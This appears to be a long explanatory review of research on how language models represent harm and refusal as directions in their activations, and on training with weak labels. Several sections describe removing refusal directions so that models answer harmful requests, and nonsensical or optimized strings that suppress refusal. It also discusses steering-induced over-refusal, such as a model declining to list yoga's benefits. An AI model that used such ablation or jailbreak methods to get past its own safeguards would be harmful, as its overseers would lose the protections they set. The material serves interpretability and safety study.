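# How language models represent harm and refusal across many directions, and what this means for training on weak labels

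## Directions, subspaces and weak labels in language models

Chat models are language models trained to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A chat model turns each request into long lists of numbers, and simple geometry on those numbers can separate harmful requests from harmless ones before the model starts its reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal in 13 open chat models to one direction in the space of these numbers. Researchers have since studied categories of harm separately, and the signals for fraud, hate speech and malware only partly overlap. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separates a component that the categories share from a remainder specific to each.

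This matters for training models to be harmless, which relies on example requests that people have labeled harmful or harmless. Real labels contain errors and gaps. If "harmless" is many concepts rather than one, can training on a single imperfect set of labels bring out all of them? The question draws on research into the geometry of models' internal representations and research into learning from unreliable supervision, which use different vocabularies.

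### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama-2-7B), and passes that vector through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step for token t at layer l as

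h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes one token at a time. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and the vector h at a given token and layer is the *activation*.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation can hold information only about the text up to that point. A signal about a whole request must therefore be read at or after the request's last token. Most studies use either the last token of the user's instruction or the last token of the full prompt, which includes a few fixed tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the end of the prompt cluster mainly by whether the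 model goes on to refuse. Interpreting a "harm direction" therefore requires knowing which layer and token position it came from.

### Finding a direction

A *direction* is a vector of length one in activation space along which some property varies. There are two common ways of finding one, and a toy case with two numbers per activation, in place of thousands, shows how they come apart. Take three harmless and three harmful prompts:

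| Prompt | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless B | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless C | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful B | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful C | (6, 4) | 6 | 2 |

*Difference-in-means* subtracts the average activation of the harmless prompts, (2, 2), from that of the harmful ones, (4, 2). The difference is (2, 0), which scales to the direction (1, 0). We score a prompt by multiplying its activation by this direction entry by entry and adding the results. A threshold of 3, halfway between the two groups' average scores, classifies four prompts correctly but misclassifies Harmless C, which scores too high, and Harmful A, which scores too low.

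A *linear probe* is a classifier, usually a logistic regression, with the form

probability of harm = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w a weight vector, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the outputs fit the labels. Here w = (1, −1) and b = −1 give each harmless prompt a probability of 0.27 and each harmful prompt 0.73, so the probe gets all six right. Its direction is (1, −1) scaled to length one, which is 45 degrees away from the difference-in-means.

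The difference-in-means direction and the probe's direction differ because something other than harm also varies in the data. Suppose formal wording pushes an activation along (1, 1), for harmful and harmless prompts alike. Both sets contain the same mix of formal and informal prompts, so subtracting their averages cancels the effect of formality, but formality still adds noise to each prompt's score. Training removes this noise by making the probe's direction perpendicular to the formality direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) described this behaviour as a weakness of logistic regression, which can miss the concept's actual direction even on clean data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference-in-means depends only on the two class averages, whereas a probe optimizes a classification objective over every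 training activation.

One formula covers both. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compute

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length one

where Δμ is the difference-in-means, Σ the covariance within the classes (how far, and along which lines, prompts of the same class spread), I the identity matrix and λ a number the researcher picks. A very large λ swamps the covariance and returns the difference-in-means. A very small one gives the covariance its full say, and in the toy case yields (1, −1).

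The choice of prompts affects the result at least as much as the choice of method. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with everyday ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. This kind of comparison can pick up differences in subject and style as well as harm. Park and colleagues wrote matched pairs of prompts. In one pair, both prompts ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, and the only difference is whether the crop is cannabis or tomatoes. Matching the prompts this way removes most of the difference in subject, so more of the remaining difference reflects harm.

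Most studies grade a direction by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the table above, the difference-in-means direction scores the positive example higher in 7 of the 9 possible positive-negative pairs, counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 0.78. The probe does so in all 9, for an AUROC of 1.

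Some researchers use *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) to look for directions without labels. An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and training penalizes both poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Because it doesn't rely on labels, an SAE may find distinctions that nobody thought to annotate, but a person still has to work out what each feature represents.

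### Comparing directions

*Cosine similarity* is the usual measure of how closely two directions agree. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The two toy directions have a cosine of 0.71. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between a fraud direction and a hate direction may look small but would be far above that baseline.

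Several directions span a *subspace*, which is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding them. The *rank* of a set of directions is the number of independent directions in it. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank two because the third is the sum of the other two. Researchers compare two subspaces using *principal angles*, which extend the idea of the angle between two lines. These angles are all zero if the subspaces coincide and all 90 degrees if every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other.

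Strict rank is nearly useless on measured data because noise makes every estimated direction slightly independent of the rest, so 55 estimated harm directions will almost always have rank 55. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained one probe for each of 55 kinds of harm and used *effective rank* instead. They stacked the probe directions into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the stack lies along each of a series of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is the smallest number of axes whose squared singular values add up to a chosen share of the total. For example, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5 have squares of 9, 1 and 0.25. The first axis holds 88 per cent of the total and the first two hold 98 per cent, so the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 85 per cent and 2 at a threshold of 95 per cent. Any count of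 harm dimensions therefore depends on a threshold, and different thresholds can give different counts from the same data.

### Reading a property and testing its effect

A probe shows that an activation contains information about harm, but testing whether the model's behaviour depends on that information requires an intervention. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation, giving x + a·v, to test how the output changes. *Ablation* removes the component along v, giving x − (x · v)v, to test whether a behaviour survives. In the toy case, ablating (1, 0) from Harmful B turns (4, 2) into (0, 2).

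The best direction for reading is not always the best for steering, as the toy case shows. As a probe, the vector (1, −1) ignores formality completely. But steering with it makes the prompt both more harmful and less formal, because it equals two steps along the harm direction (1, 0) minus one step along the formality direction (1, 1). Steering with the difference-in-means changes only harm.

Sadeghi and Becker measured the gap between probing and steering in three open models, for truthfulness and for sentiment. They compared directions at an equal side effect, meaning an equal disturbance of the model's predictions on neutral text, so that differences in steering strength would not skew the comparison. The best probing directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference-in-means. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe moved the model's answers only 21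 to 64 per cent as far as steering with the difference-in-means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference-in-means, which the researchers attributed largely to using different texts for probing and steering. Neither concept is harm, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but a direction that detects harm well may also steer poorly.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes to Llama-2-7B activations to predict the birth years of named people. They then swapped the component along the probe's direction from one person's activation into another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. A plain least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but the squared error after the swap was 13.7, the same as without the swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less well but reduced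 the error after the swap to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction they had optimized for the swap itself.

Least squares gives each principal axis of the activations a weight equal to the axis's covariance with the label divided by its variance. If activations barely vary along an axis, the denominator is tiny, so a chance correlation in the sample can give that axis a huge weight. A ridge penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the denominator. Shah and colleagues trained each of their harm probes on ten harmful and ten ordinary prompts, and chance correlations are common in samples that small. High accuracy from such a probe is good evidence that the model's activations distinguish the prompts, but weak evidence about which direction the model uses.

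Interventions need controls too. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", the share of uncertain wrong answers that became "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Steering in a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Without this control, we would credit the "unknown" direction with some changes that a random direction also causes.

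### Lists of harms

Researchers have to define fraud and hate as separate categories before they can test whether the two have different directions. Much of the work on harm geometry takes its categories from CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced CatQA to test the safety of fine-tuned models, and drew its 11 categories from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. Each category has 5 subcategories of 10 questions.

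| Harm category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | theft and robbery; cybercrime; drugs; weapons; human trafficking |
| Child abuse | neglect; physical abuse; emotional or psychological abuse; predators online; content that sexually exploits children |
| Hate, harassment and violence | hatred of a race or ethnic group; intolerance of a religion; violence based on gender; extremism and terrorism; cyberbullying |
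| Malware and viruses | ransomware; spyware; adware; trojans; malicious software in general |
| Physical harm | assault and battery; self-harm; making weapons; handling hazardous materials; unsafe practices |
| Economic harm | investment scams; employment scams; financial fraud; manipulating markets; stealing intellectual property |
| Fraud and deception | scamming; phishing; counterfeiting; identity theft; false advertising |
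| Adult content | erotic text; pornography; nude images; explicit sexual dialogue; adult humour |
| Political campaigning | lobbying; activism; advertising for elections; partisan commentary; misinformation about politics |
| Privacy violation | surveillance; tracking where someone is; stealing data; making deepfakes; doxxing (publishing someone's private details) |
| Tailored financial advice | retirement planning; managing debt; tax planning; investing in property; advice on personal investments |

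The list comes from company policy. It includes retirement planning and lobbying alongside human trafficking, presumably because a provider would rather its model avoided those two topics. Some categories also overlap. Investment scams fall under economic harm and scamming falls under fraud, while weapons appear in two places. The directions for economic harm and fraud would therefore probably lie close together whatever the model does internally.

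Other datasets divide harm differently. BeaverTails, a larger dataset that *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) uses alongside CatQA, has 14 harm categories. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) has 20 subcategories, adapted from an industry taxonomy, and some of them contain fewer than 20 usable questions. The number of harm categories is a design choice, so the number of harm directions a study finds partly reflects how many the researchers looked for.

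### Weak labels and what they can bring out

*Weak labels* are labels from a supervisor less capable or less reliable than one would like. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) examined them because they worried that people may one day have to supervise models whose work they can't properly judge. To simulate that situation, they had a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct labels, then used its predictions on new examples, mistakes included, as the weak labels for training the large model, the student. They also trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate the student's best possible performance, or ceiling.

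If the student ends up better than its supervisor, that is *weak-to-strong generalization*, and Burns and colleagues saw it in nearly every setting they tried. Theorists are still working out when it should occur, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models. The standard score is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

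If a supervisor has 60 per cent accuracy, its student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student recovers 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The score can also be negative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports an average of −337 per cent for one way of combining several weak supervisors, so the student did far worse than its supervision. The PGR is also sensitive to noise when supervisor and ceiling are close. With the supervisor at 60 and the ceiling at 62, one point of noise in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5.

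For harm, the more important problem is that an average can hide differences between categories. Suppose the test covers fraud and hate equally, and the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 80 on both. A student that scores 80 on fraud and 64 on hate averages 72, so its overall PGR is 0.6, as before, but its PGR is 1.0 on fraud and only 0.2 on hate.

Burns and colleagues argue that a strong student model can outperform its weaker supervisor because the student has already formed good representations of many tasks in its original training, and the labels only have to indicate which task the trainer wants. In this account, called *elicitation*, training should bring out a concept that the strong model already represents saliently. As a rough gauge of salience, they trained linear probes on the model's final activations. With correct labels, the probes averaged 72 per cent on a set of language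 tasks, against 82 per cent for full fine-tuning, so most of the concepts were partly but not wholly available along a direction. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probes on correct ones, the average rose to 78 per cent, so the flawed labels had made the right concept easier to read. The researchers left open what makes one concept easier to elicit than another.

The type of error in the labels matters as much as the number. In a synthetic test, Burns and colleagues built weak supervisors from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce their mistakes exactly. The student largely did so, and performed little better than its supervisors. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student performed much better than its supervisors.

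A small example shows how wrong labels could affect the difference-in-means when harm has several directions. Suppose 200 harmless prompts lie at (0, 0), 100 fraud prompts at (2, 0) and 100 hate prompts at (0, 2). With correct labels, the difference-in-means is (1, 1). If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, it shrinks to (0.5, 0.5) but keeps its direction. In general, when there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, flipping a share p of the labels at random multiplies the difference by 1 − 2p. If the supervisor instead marks every hate prompt as harmless, a quarter of the labels are still wrong, but the difference becomes (2, −0.67). Hate prompts then score lower than harmless ones, because their dot product with this difference is −1.33, compared with 0 for harmless prompts.

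The labels here failed in their *label coverage*, meaning which harm categories they include and mark correctly. More data of the same kind would not help, but a component common to all harm would. If each harmful prompt has a third coordinate of 2, harmless prompts have 0, and the labels contain the same mistake, hate prompts score 1.33 and fraud prompts 6.67. Hate prompts then rank above harmless ones, but a threshold halfway between the two labelled averages still classes them as harmless. If the shared coordinate is 4, hate prompts cross the threshold even though all of them are mislabelled. These numbers are only a guide, because fine-tuning a real model also changes its activations, which this calculation holds fixed. They do suggest that how much one weak set of labels can bring out depends heavily on how much the harm categories share.

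## Refusal as a single direction and as a cone of directions

The claim that one direction controls refusal rests on two interventions. Arditi and colleagues picked one difference-in-means direction for each of a set of chat models, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating that direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, replying that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A reply can lack those phrases and still be useless, so they also had a classifier judge whether each reply was harmful.

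They described the direction as "necessary and sufficient" for refusal because ablating its component mostly eliminates refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. But a direction can pass both tests without being the only one that does. Suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its activation add up to more than 3, with harmful prompts at (2, 2) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Setting either number to zero brings the sum for a harmful prompt down to 2, so the model stops refusing. Adding 4 to either number makes it refuse a harmless prompt. The directions for the two numbers are at right angles, yet each passes both tests.

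The direction was also not always necessary for refusal. On a second benchmark, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed answered 79.9 per cent of harmful requests without its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6 per cent with it. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 per cent. Qwen 7B showed little difference. The Llama-2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but the researchers doubted that its content alone explained the gap.

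A smaller experiment, using one string and one model, tested whether the direction matters when nobody intervenes on the activations. Certain nonsensical strings get chat models to comply when appended to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, the string cut the activation's component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length left it high.

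Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to find such directions. The name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect. They left its meaning open, noting that it could equally represent "harm" or "danger", which later studies measure separately from refusal.

### Two properties and a cone

Subtracting averages gives one direction for each layer and token position, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead specified the properties a refusal direction should have, then searched for directions with those properties by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimization also used to train the models.

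They required two properties of a refusal direction. Under *monotonic scaling*, the probability of refusal must rise steadily as more of the direction is added to the activation, and fall as more is subtracted. Under *surgical ablation*, removing the direction must make the model answer harmful prompts it previously refused, without changing its behaviour on harmless prompts. The condition on harmless prompts excludes crude interventions, such as an ablation that stops refusals by turning every reply into gibberish.

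The researchers studied seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first looked for a single direction in each model. Ablating the optimized direction was about as effective as ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one raised the rate of harmful answers, as scored by a judge model, from under 10 per cent to between 53 and 80 per cent. Ablating the difference-in-means direction also lowered scores by 3 to 8 points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the optimized direction, that loss was 40 per cent smaller on average.

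Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar drop, and suggested that the benchmark's topics, such as stereotypes and conspiracy theories, are close to those that models refuse. That doesn't fully explain why two directions that removed refusal equally well lowered the score by different amounts. The difference-in-means direction probably carries something besides refusal, because it averages over everything that separates the two sets of prompts.

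The next step was to look for whole regions of directions. A *refusal cone* of dimension N is the set

R = {λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0}

where the vectors b₁ to b_N have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and every direction in the set has both properties. In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of a plane. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). In three dimensions it has the shape of the space in the corner of a room.

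The weights must be non-negative because subtracting a refusal direction weakens refusal, so a negative weight could cancel the effect of the positive ones. The axes must be perpendicular because the search could otherwise return several near-copies of one direction and count each as a separate dimension. The cone covers a quarter of the directions in the subspace its axes span when there are two axes, and one thirty-second when there are five.

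### How many dimensions the cones have

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so they checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and ablating them one at a time.

A cone's dimension, here five, depends on how weak an effect one accepts at its edges, much as effective rank depends on a threshold. The researchers preferred a set of axes that all worked, but when they found none, they kept the set whose random samples worked best. A cone reported as five-dimensional can therefore contain directions with little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest samples became markedly less effective when the cone reached five dimensions.

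In all four Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the weakest directions became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, and the decline was faster in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that wider activations leave more room for perpendicular directions that affect refusal. The 14B model has 5,120 numbers per activation, against 1,536 in the 1.5B model. This explanation is plausible, but larger models also differ in depth and total capacity, and four models from one family aren't enough to separate these explanations. Failing to find a larger cone also doesn't prove that none exists.

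Inducing refusal was much easier than removing it. When the researchers added directions from the Qwen cones to activations on harmless prompts, most directions produced refusals, even in cones where ablating the weakest directions had little effect.

They also tested whether different directions in a cone have different effects. In Gemma 2 2B, they sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and counted only the most effective one for each prompt. For comparison, they used a single direction to generate the same number of replies with random variation in the wording. With few samples, the cone did better, which suggests that different directions work on different prompts. With many samples, the random variation mattered more than the choice of direction. Adding dimensions to the cone improved the results up to four dimensions, but not beyond that.

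### Why perpendicular directions can interact

It is tempting to read perpendicular directions as separate mechanisms, because at a single layer, ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged. If r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, then

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

since r · v is zero. But the next layer computes something new from the whole activation. Suppose it adds the first number to the second whenever the first is positive. The activation (2, 1) then becomes (2, 3). If we ablate the first number beforehand, the activation is (0, 1), and it remains (0, 1) after the layer. The second number ends at 1 instead of 3, although the two directions are exactly perpendicular.

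Wollschläger and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They then measured how strongly 128 harmful prompts expressed each direction, using the cosine similarity between the direction and the activation at the last token. Ablating either direction reduced the expression of the other in later layers. They found similar interactions in other models.

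Refusal interacts similarly with very different traits. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, a 2026 paper, studies a compliant-persona direction that suppresses refusal. Its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, and the paper concludes that direct cancellation can't explain the effect. Some cancellation is still possible, since moving Qwen's activations ten units along the persona direction would lower their refusal component by 2.8. But exactly opposite directions would have a cosine of −1, so much of the effect probably passes through later layers.

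### Representational independence

Because perpendicularity says so little, Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter standard. Two directions are *representationally independent* if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. For directions λ and μ, the condition is that

cos(x, λ) before ablating μ = cos(x, λ) after ablating μ

at each layer, and the same with λ and μ exchanged. If the first direction influenced the second through any intermediate computation, the change would show up in some later layer.

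They repeated the search with a penalty on such changes and found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that affected refusal. This direction and the difference-in-means direction barely altered each other's expression, so the two are approximately independent. The penalty covered only the first 90 per cent of layers, because applying it near the output constrained the model's replies too much.

The researchers also searched for more directions, each independent of the difference-in-means and of all those already found. Several of these reduced refusal much more than random vectors did, though each new direction tended to have a smaller effect than the last. The researchers suggested that either the added constraints made the search harder or the model has only a few independent directions to find. Results also varied a good deal between runs, so they kept the best of five candidates each time.

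In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of the independent directions together reduced refusal further. Ablating four reduced it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did, and ablating more than four added little. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement, which suggests that the independent directions are not all versions of the same signal.

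The search might have found directions that no ordinary prompt ever affects. To check, the researchers looked for text that would lower the expression of the first independent direction. The text they found led the model to comply 36 per cent of the time, close to the rate from ablating that direction. Input text can therefore affect the direction, but because the researchers optimized this text, the result doesn't show how often everyday requests do.

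The researchers optimized every direction on the same target responses, which they say may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also say the cones they found may not be the only regions that control refusal.

### How one readout can look like a cone

Does a cone mean that a model has several ways of arriving at a refusal? It helps to work through the opposite assumption. Call a direction a *readout* if refusal depends only on the activation's dot product with it, and suppose a model has a single readout,

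r = (1, 1, 1)/√3

with refusal whenever the reading, r · x, exceeds a threshold. Adding a unit vector u raises the reading by u · r. For the axis (1, 0, 0) the rise is 0.58, and for r itself it is 1. Every other unit vector with no negative entries falls in between. All the directions in this three-dimensional cone therefore induce refusal, and all do so more strongly as we add more of them. Someone who searched by steering alone would find a full cone in a model with one readout.

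This is because each axis has a component along r. We can write (1, 0, 0) as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) plus (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The first part lies along the readout and the second is perpendicular to it, so only the first affects refusal.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalizes the argument. For small interventions, a matrix J converts a change in the activation into a change in the output. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then adding v₀ to a steering vector v doesn't change its effect, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. Whenever such a v₀ exists, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, and we can't determine from that effect which of them the model uses.

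Their experiments support a weaker version of this. They tested five traits, including politeness and sentiment but not refusal, in two small models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations on average. But a perpendicular vector of matching length shifted the next-token scores 54 to 84 per cent as much as steering did in Llama, and 85 to 105 per cent as much in Qwen. So the perpendicular vectors changed what the models computed, but the trait classifiers mostly didn't detect the change. A count of refusals is also a coarse measure, and could miss similar differences between the directions in a cone.

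Ablation is a harder test than steering because we can compensate for a poorly aligned steering vector by adding more of it, but ablation can't remove more than is there. Suppose harmful prompts sit at (2, 2, 2), with a reading of 3.46. Ablating r reduces the reading to zero, while ablating the axis (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 2, 2), with a reading of 2.31. If the refusal threshold is 3, a drop to 2.31 is enough to stop the refusal, and every direction in the cone passes. If the threshold is 2, directions near r pass but the axes fail.

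Ablation also rules out directions that harmful prompts don't use. If the prompts sat at (3, 3, 0) instead, adding (0, 0, 1) would still push the model towards refusal, but ablating it would change nothing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports a similar contrast for directions computed separately for each type of refusal. Steering with any of these directions has similar effects, but ablation leaves several refusal components in place.

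Even so, a cone that passes the ablation test can come from a single readout direction, r. The squared cosines between r and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at least one axis of an N-dimensional cone has a squared cosine of at most 1/N with r. If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones only along r, and harmless prompts are at zero, ablating that axis removes at most 1/N of the reading.

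| Dimensions of the cone | Most that the weakest axis can add to the reading, per unit | Most of the reading that ablating the weakest axis can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 20% |

Real experiments intervene at many layers and real prompts vary in more ways, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. But a single readout predicts two of the patterns that Wollschläger and colleagues found, so neither pattern is evidence for several mechanisms. The weakest directions get worse as the cone gains dimensions, and inducing refusal degrades less than removing it.

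In the independence results for Gemma 2 2B, ablating another direction reduced refusal while barely changing the expression of the difference-in-means direction over the layers tested. Refusal therefore can't depend only on the difference-in-means direction, unless the small remaining changes or the untested final layers account for the effect.

Independent directions are evidence that refusal has separate inputs, but a different single readout could still combine them. In the example, setting the first number to zero leaves the other two unchanged, so the three axes are independent, and ablating more of them lowers the reading further. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which compares refusals with wrong answers, describes such a case, in which two refusal-related directions 81 degrees apart act through one causal channel.

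The comparison of sampled directions in Gemma 2 2B is more direct evidence against a single readout. If a model had one linear readout and the search had found its exact direction, ablating that direction would reduce the reading to zero on every prompt, and no other direction could do better on any of them. Yet choosing among several directions worked better than using one. This advantage appeared only with small numbers of samples, though, and the search may have missed the best single direction. The scores also depended on a judge's assessment of the answers, which an intervention can change in ways other than removing a refusal. Overall, there is a fairly strong case that refusal has several inputs, but only a weak one that it involves several separate decisions.

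### Directions added by safety training

Researchers can also look for multiple directions by examining what safety training changes. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The training data also included harmless requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the model's replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

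For each layer, the researchers fitted the linear map that best turned activations from before the training into activations from after it,

x_after ≈ W x_before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so they split W − I into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. The number of dimensions in the change, measured by effective rank, varied within the same model depending on the layer and the form of training. With ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, it kept rising through to the last layer.

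In the later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal about as well as a trained probe, and ablating it at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned in training. The smaller directions responded to how a request was framed. At layer 14, one was active on words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another on mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. A third responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin the reply agreeably. Ablating this third direction stopped the model from refusing jailbreaks of that kind but left its other learned refusals intact.

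Pan and colleagues then traced how directions at one layer contribute to those at another. The main direction at layer 14 contributed 0.52 to the main direction at layer 25, while the direction for fictional framing contributed −0.11 and the direction for mentions of ChatGPT contributed 0.09. This looks much like a single readout with several inputs, some of which increase refusal and some of which decrease it.

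One result doesn't fit that description well. Suppressing most of the smaller directions reduced refusal, as expected if they feed the main one, but it also moved the activations along the main direction away from those of harmless prompts. If refusal simply rose with the activation along the main direction, that activation should have moved closer to its value for harmless prompts as refusal fell. The intervention may have pushed the activations outside their usual range, where this relationship no longer holds, or refusal may depend on more than the activation along the main direction.

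The method also captures only what one round of training changed in one model. If the original model could already recognize toxic content, training would not have to add a direction for it, so the analysis would not detect one. The researchers expect more varied training data to produce more directions. Their count is therefore weak evidence of how many directions refusal involves in general, and it measures something different from the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in models without any added training.

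Neither study connects its directions to kinds of harm. The smaller directions in Llama reflect the wording of jailbreaks, and the same wording can be used to request malware or hate speech. Wollschläger and colleagues never compared the axes of their cones with harm categories, and nothing in their search would have made the axes match those categories. The search scored directions only by their effects on refusal and on harmless behaviour, and every mixture of the axes had to meet the same criteria as the axes themselves. A five-dimensional cone is therefore not evidence that a model distinguishes five kinds of harm. One could test for a link by ablating each axis in turn and checking whether refusals fall more for, say, fraud than for hate speech. Other researchers group requests by type first and then compute a direction for each type, as *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge-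 and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) does for questions a model can't answer and requests it won't fulfil.

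## Refusals of different kinds of request

Chat models turn down many requests for reasons other than harm. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, and a model has to ask for the passage if someone requests a translation but forgets to include it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether such replies use the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. They used 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks, covering four reasons for not simply answering.

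| Reason for declining | Sets of prompts, with the benchmark each comes from |
|---|---|
| Safety, policy or professional limits | general harmful requests (WildGuardMix); requests with safety concerns (CoCoNot); hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified advice (SorryBench) |
| Limits on what the model can do | unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio; requests that treat the model as a person (CoCoNot) |
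| Missing or ambiguous information | incomplete requests; indeterminate requests (CoCoNot) |
| Over-refusal | prompts that test for exaggerated caution (XSTest) |

They computed a difference-in-means direction for each set from 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones. They did this in three chat models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The benign prompts for XSTest came from XSTest itself, and those for the other ten sets came from a shared pool taken from WildGuardMix.

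The over-refusal set uses XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to annihilate bed bugs. The researchers say in an appendix that they treated its 200 unsafe prompts as requests to refuse and its 250 safe prompts as benign. The resulting direction therefore separates harmful requests from similarly worded harmless ones, rather than mistaken refusals from correct answers, as the set's name might suggest.

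### How the directions compare

In Gemma, the cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crime were the closest, at 0.92. The directions for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06.

A clustering algorithm put the directions into two groups. One contains the six safety and policy sets plus the over-refusal set, and the other contains the four sets about capability limits and missing information. The published cosines average 0.71 within the first group, 0.64 within the second and 0.42 between them. CoCoNot's safety set is in the first group with the other safety sets, and its direction has a cosine of 0.89 with that of SorryBench's crime set, so the groups don't simply follow the benchmarks.

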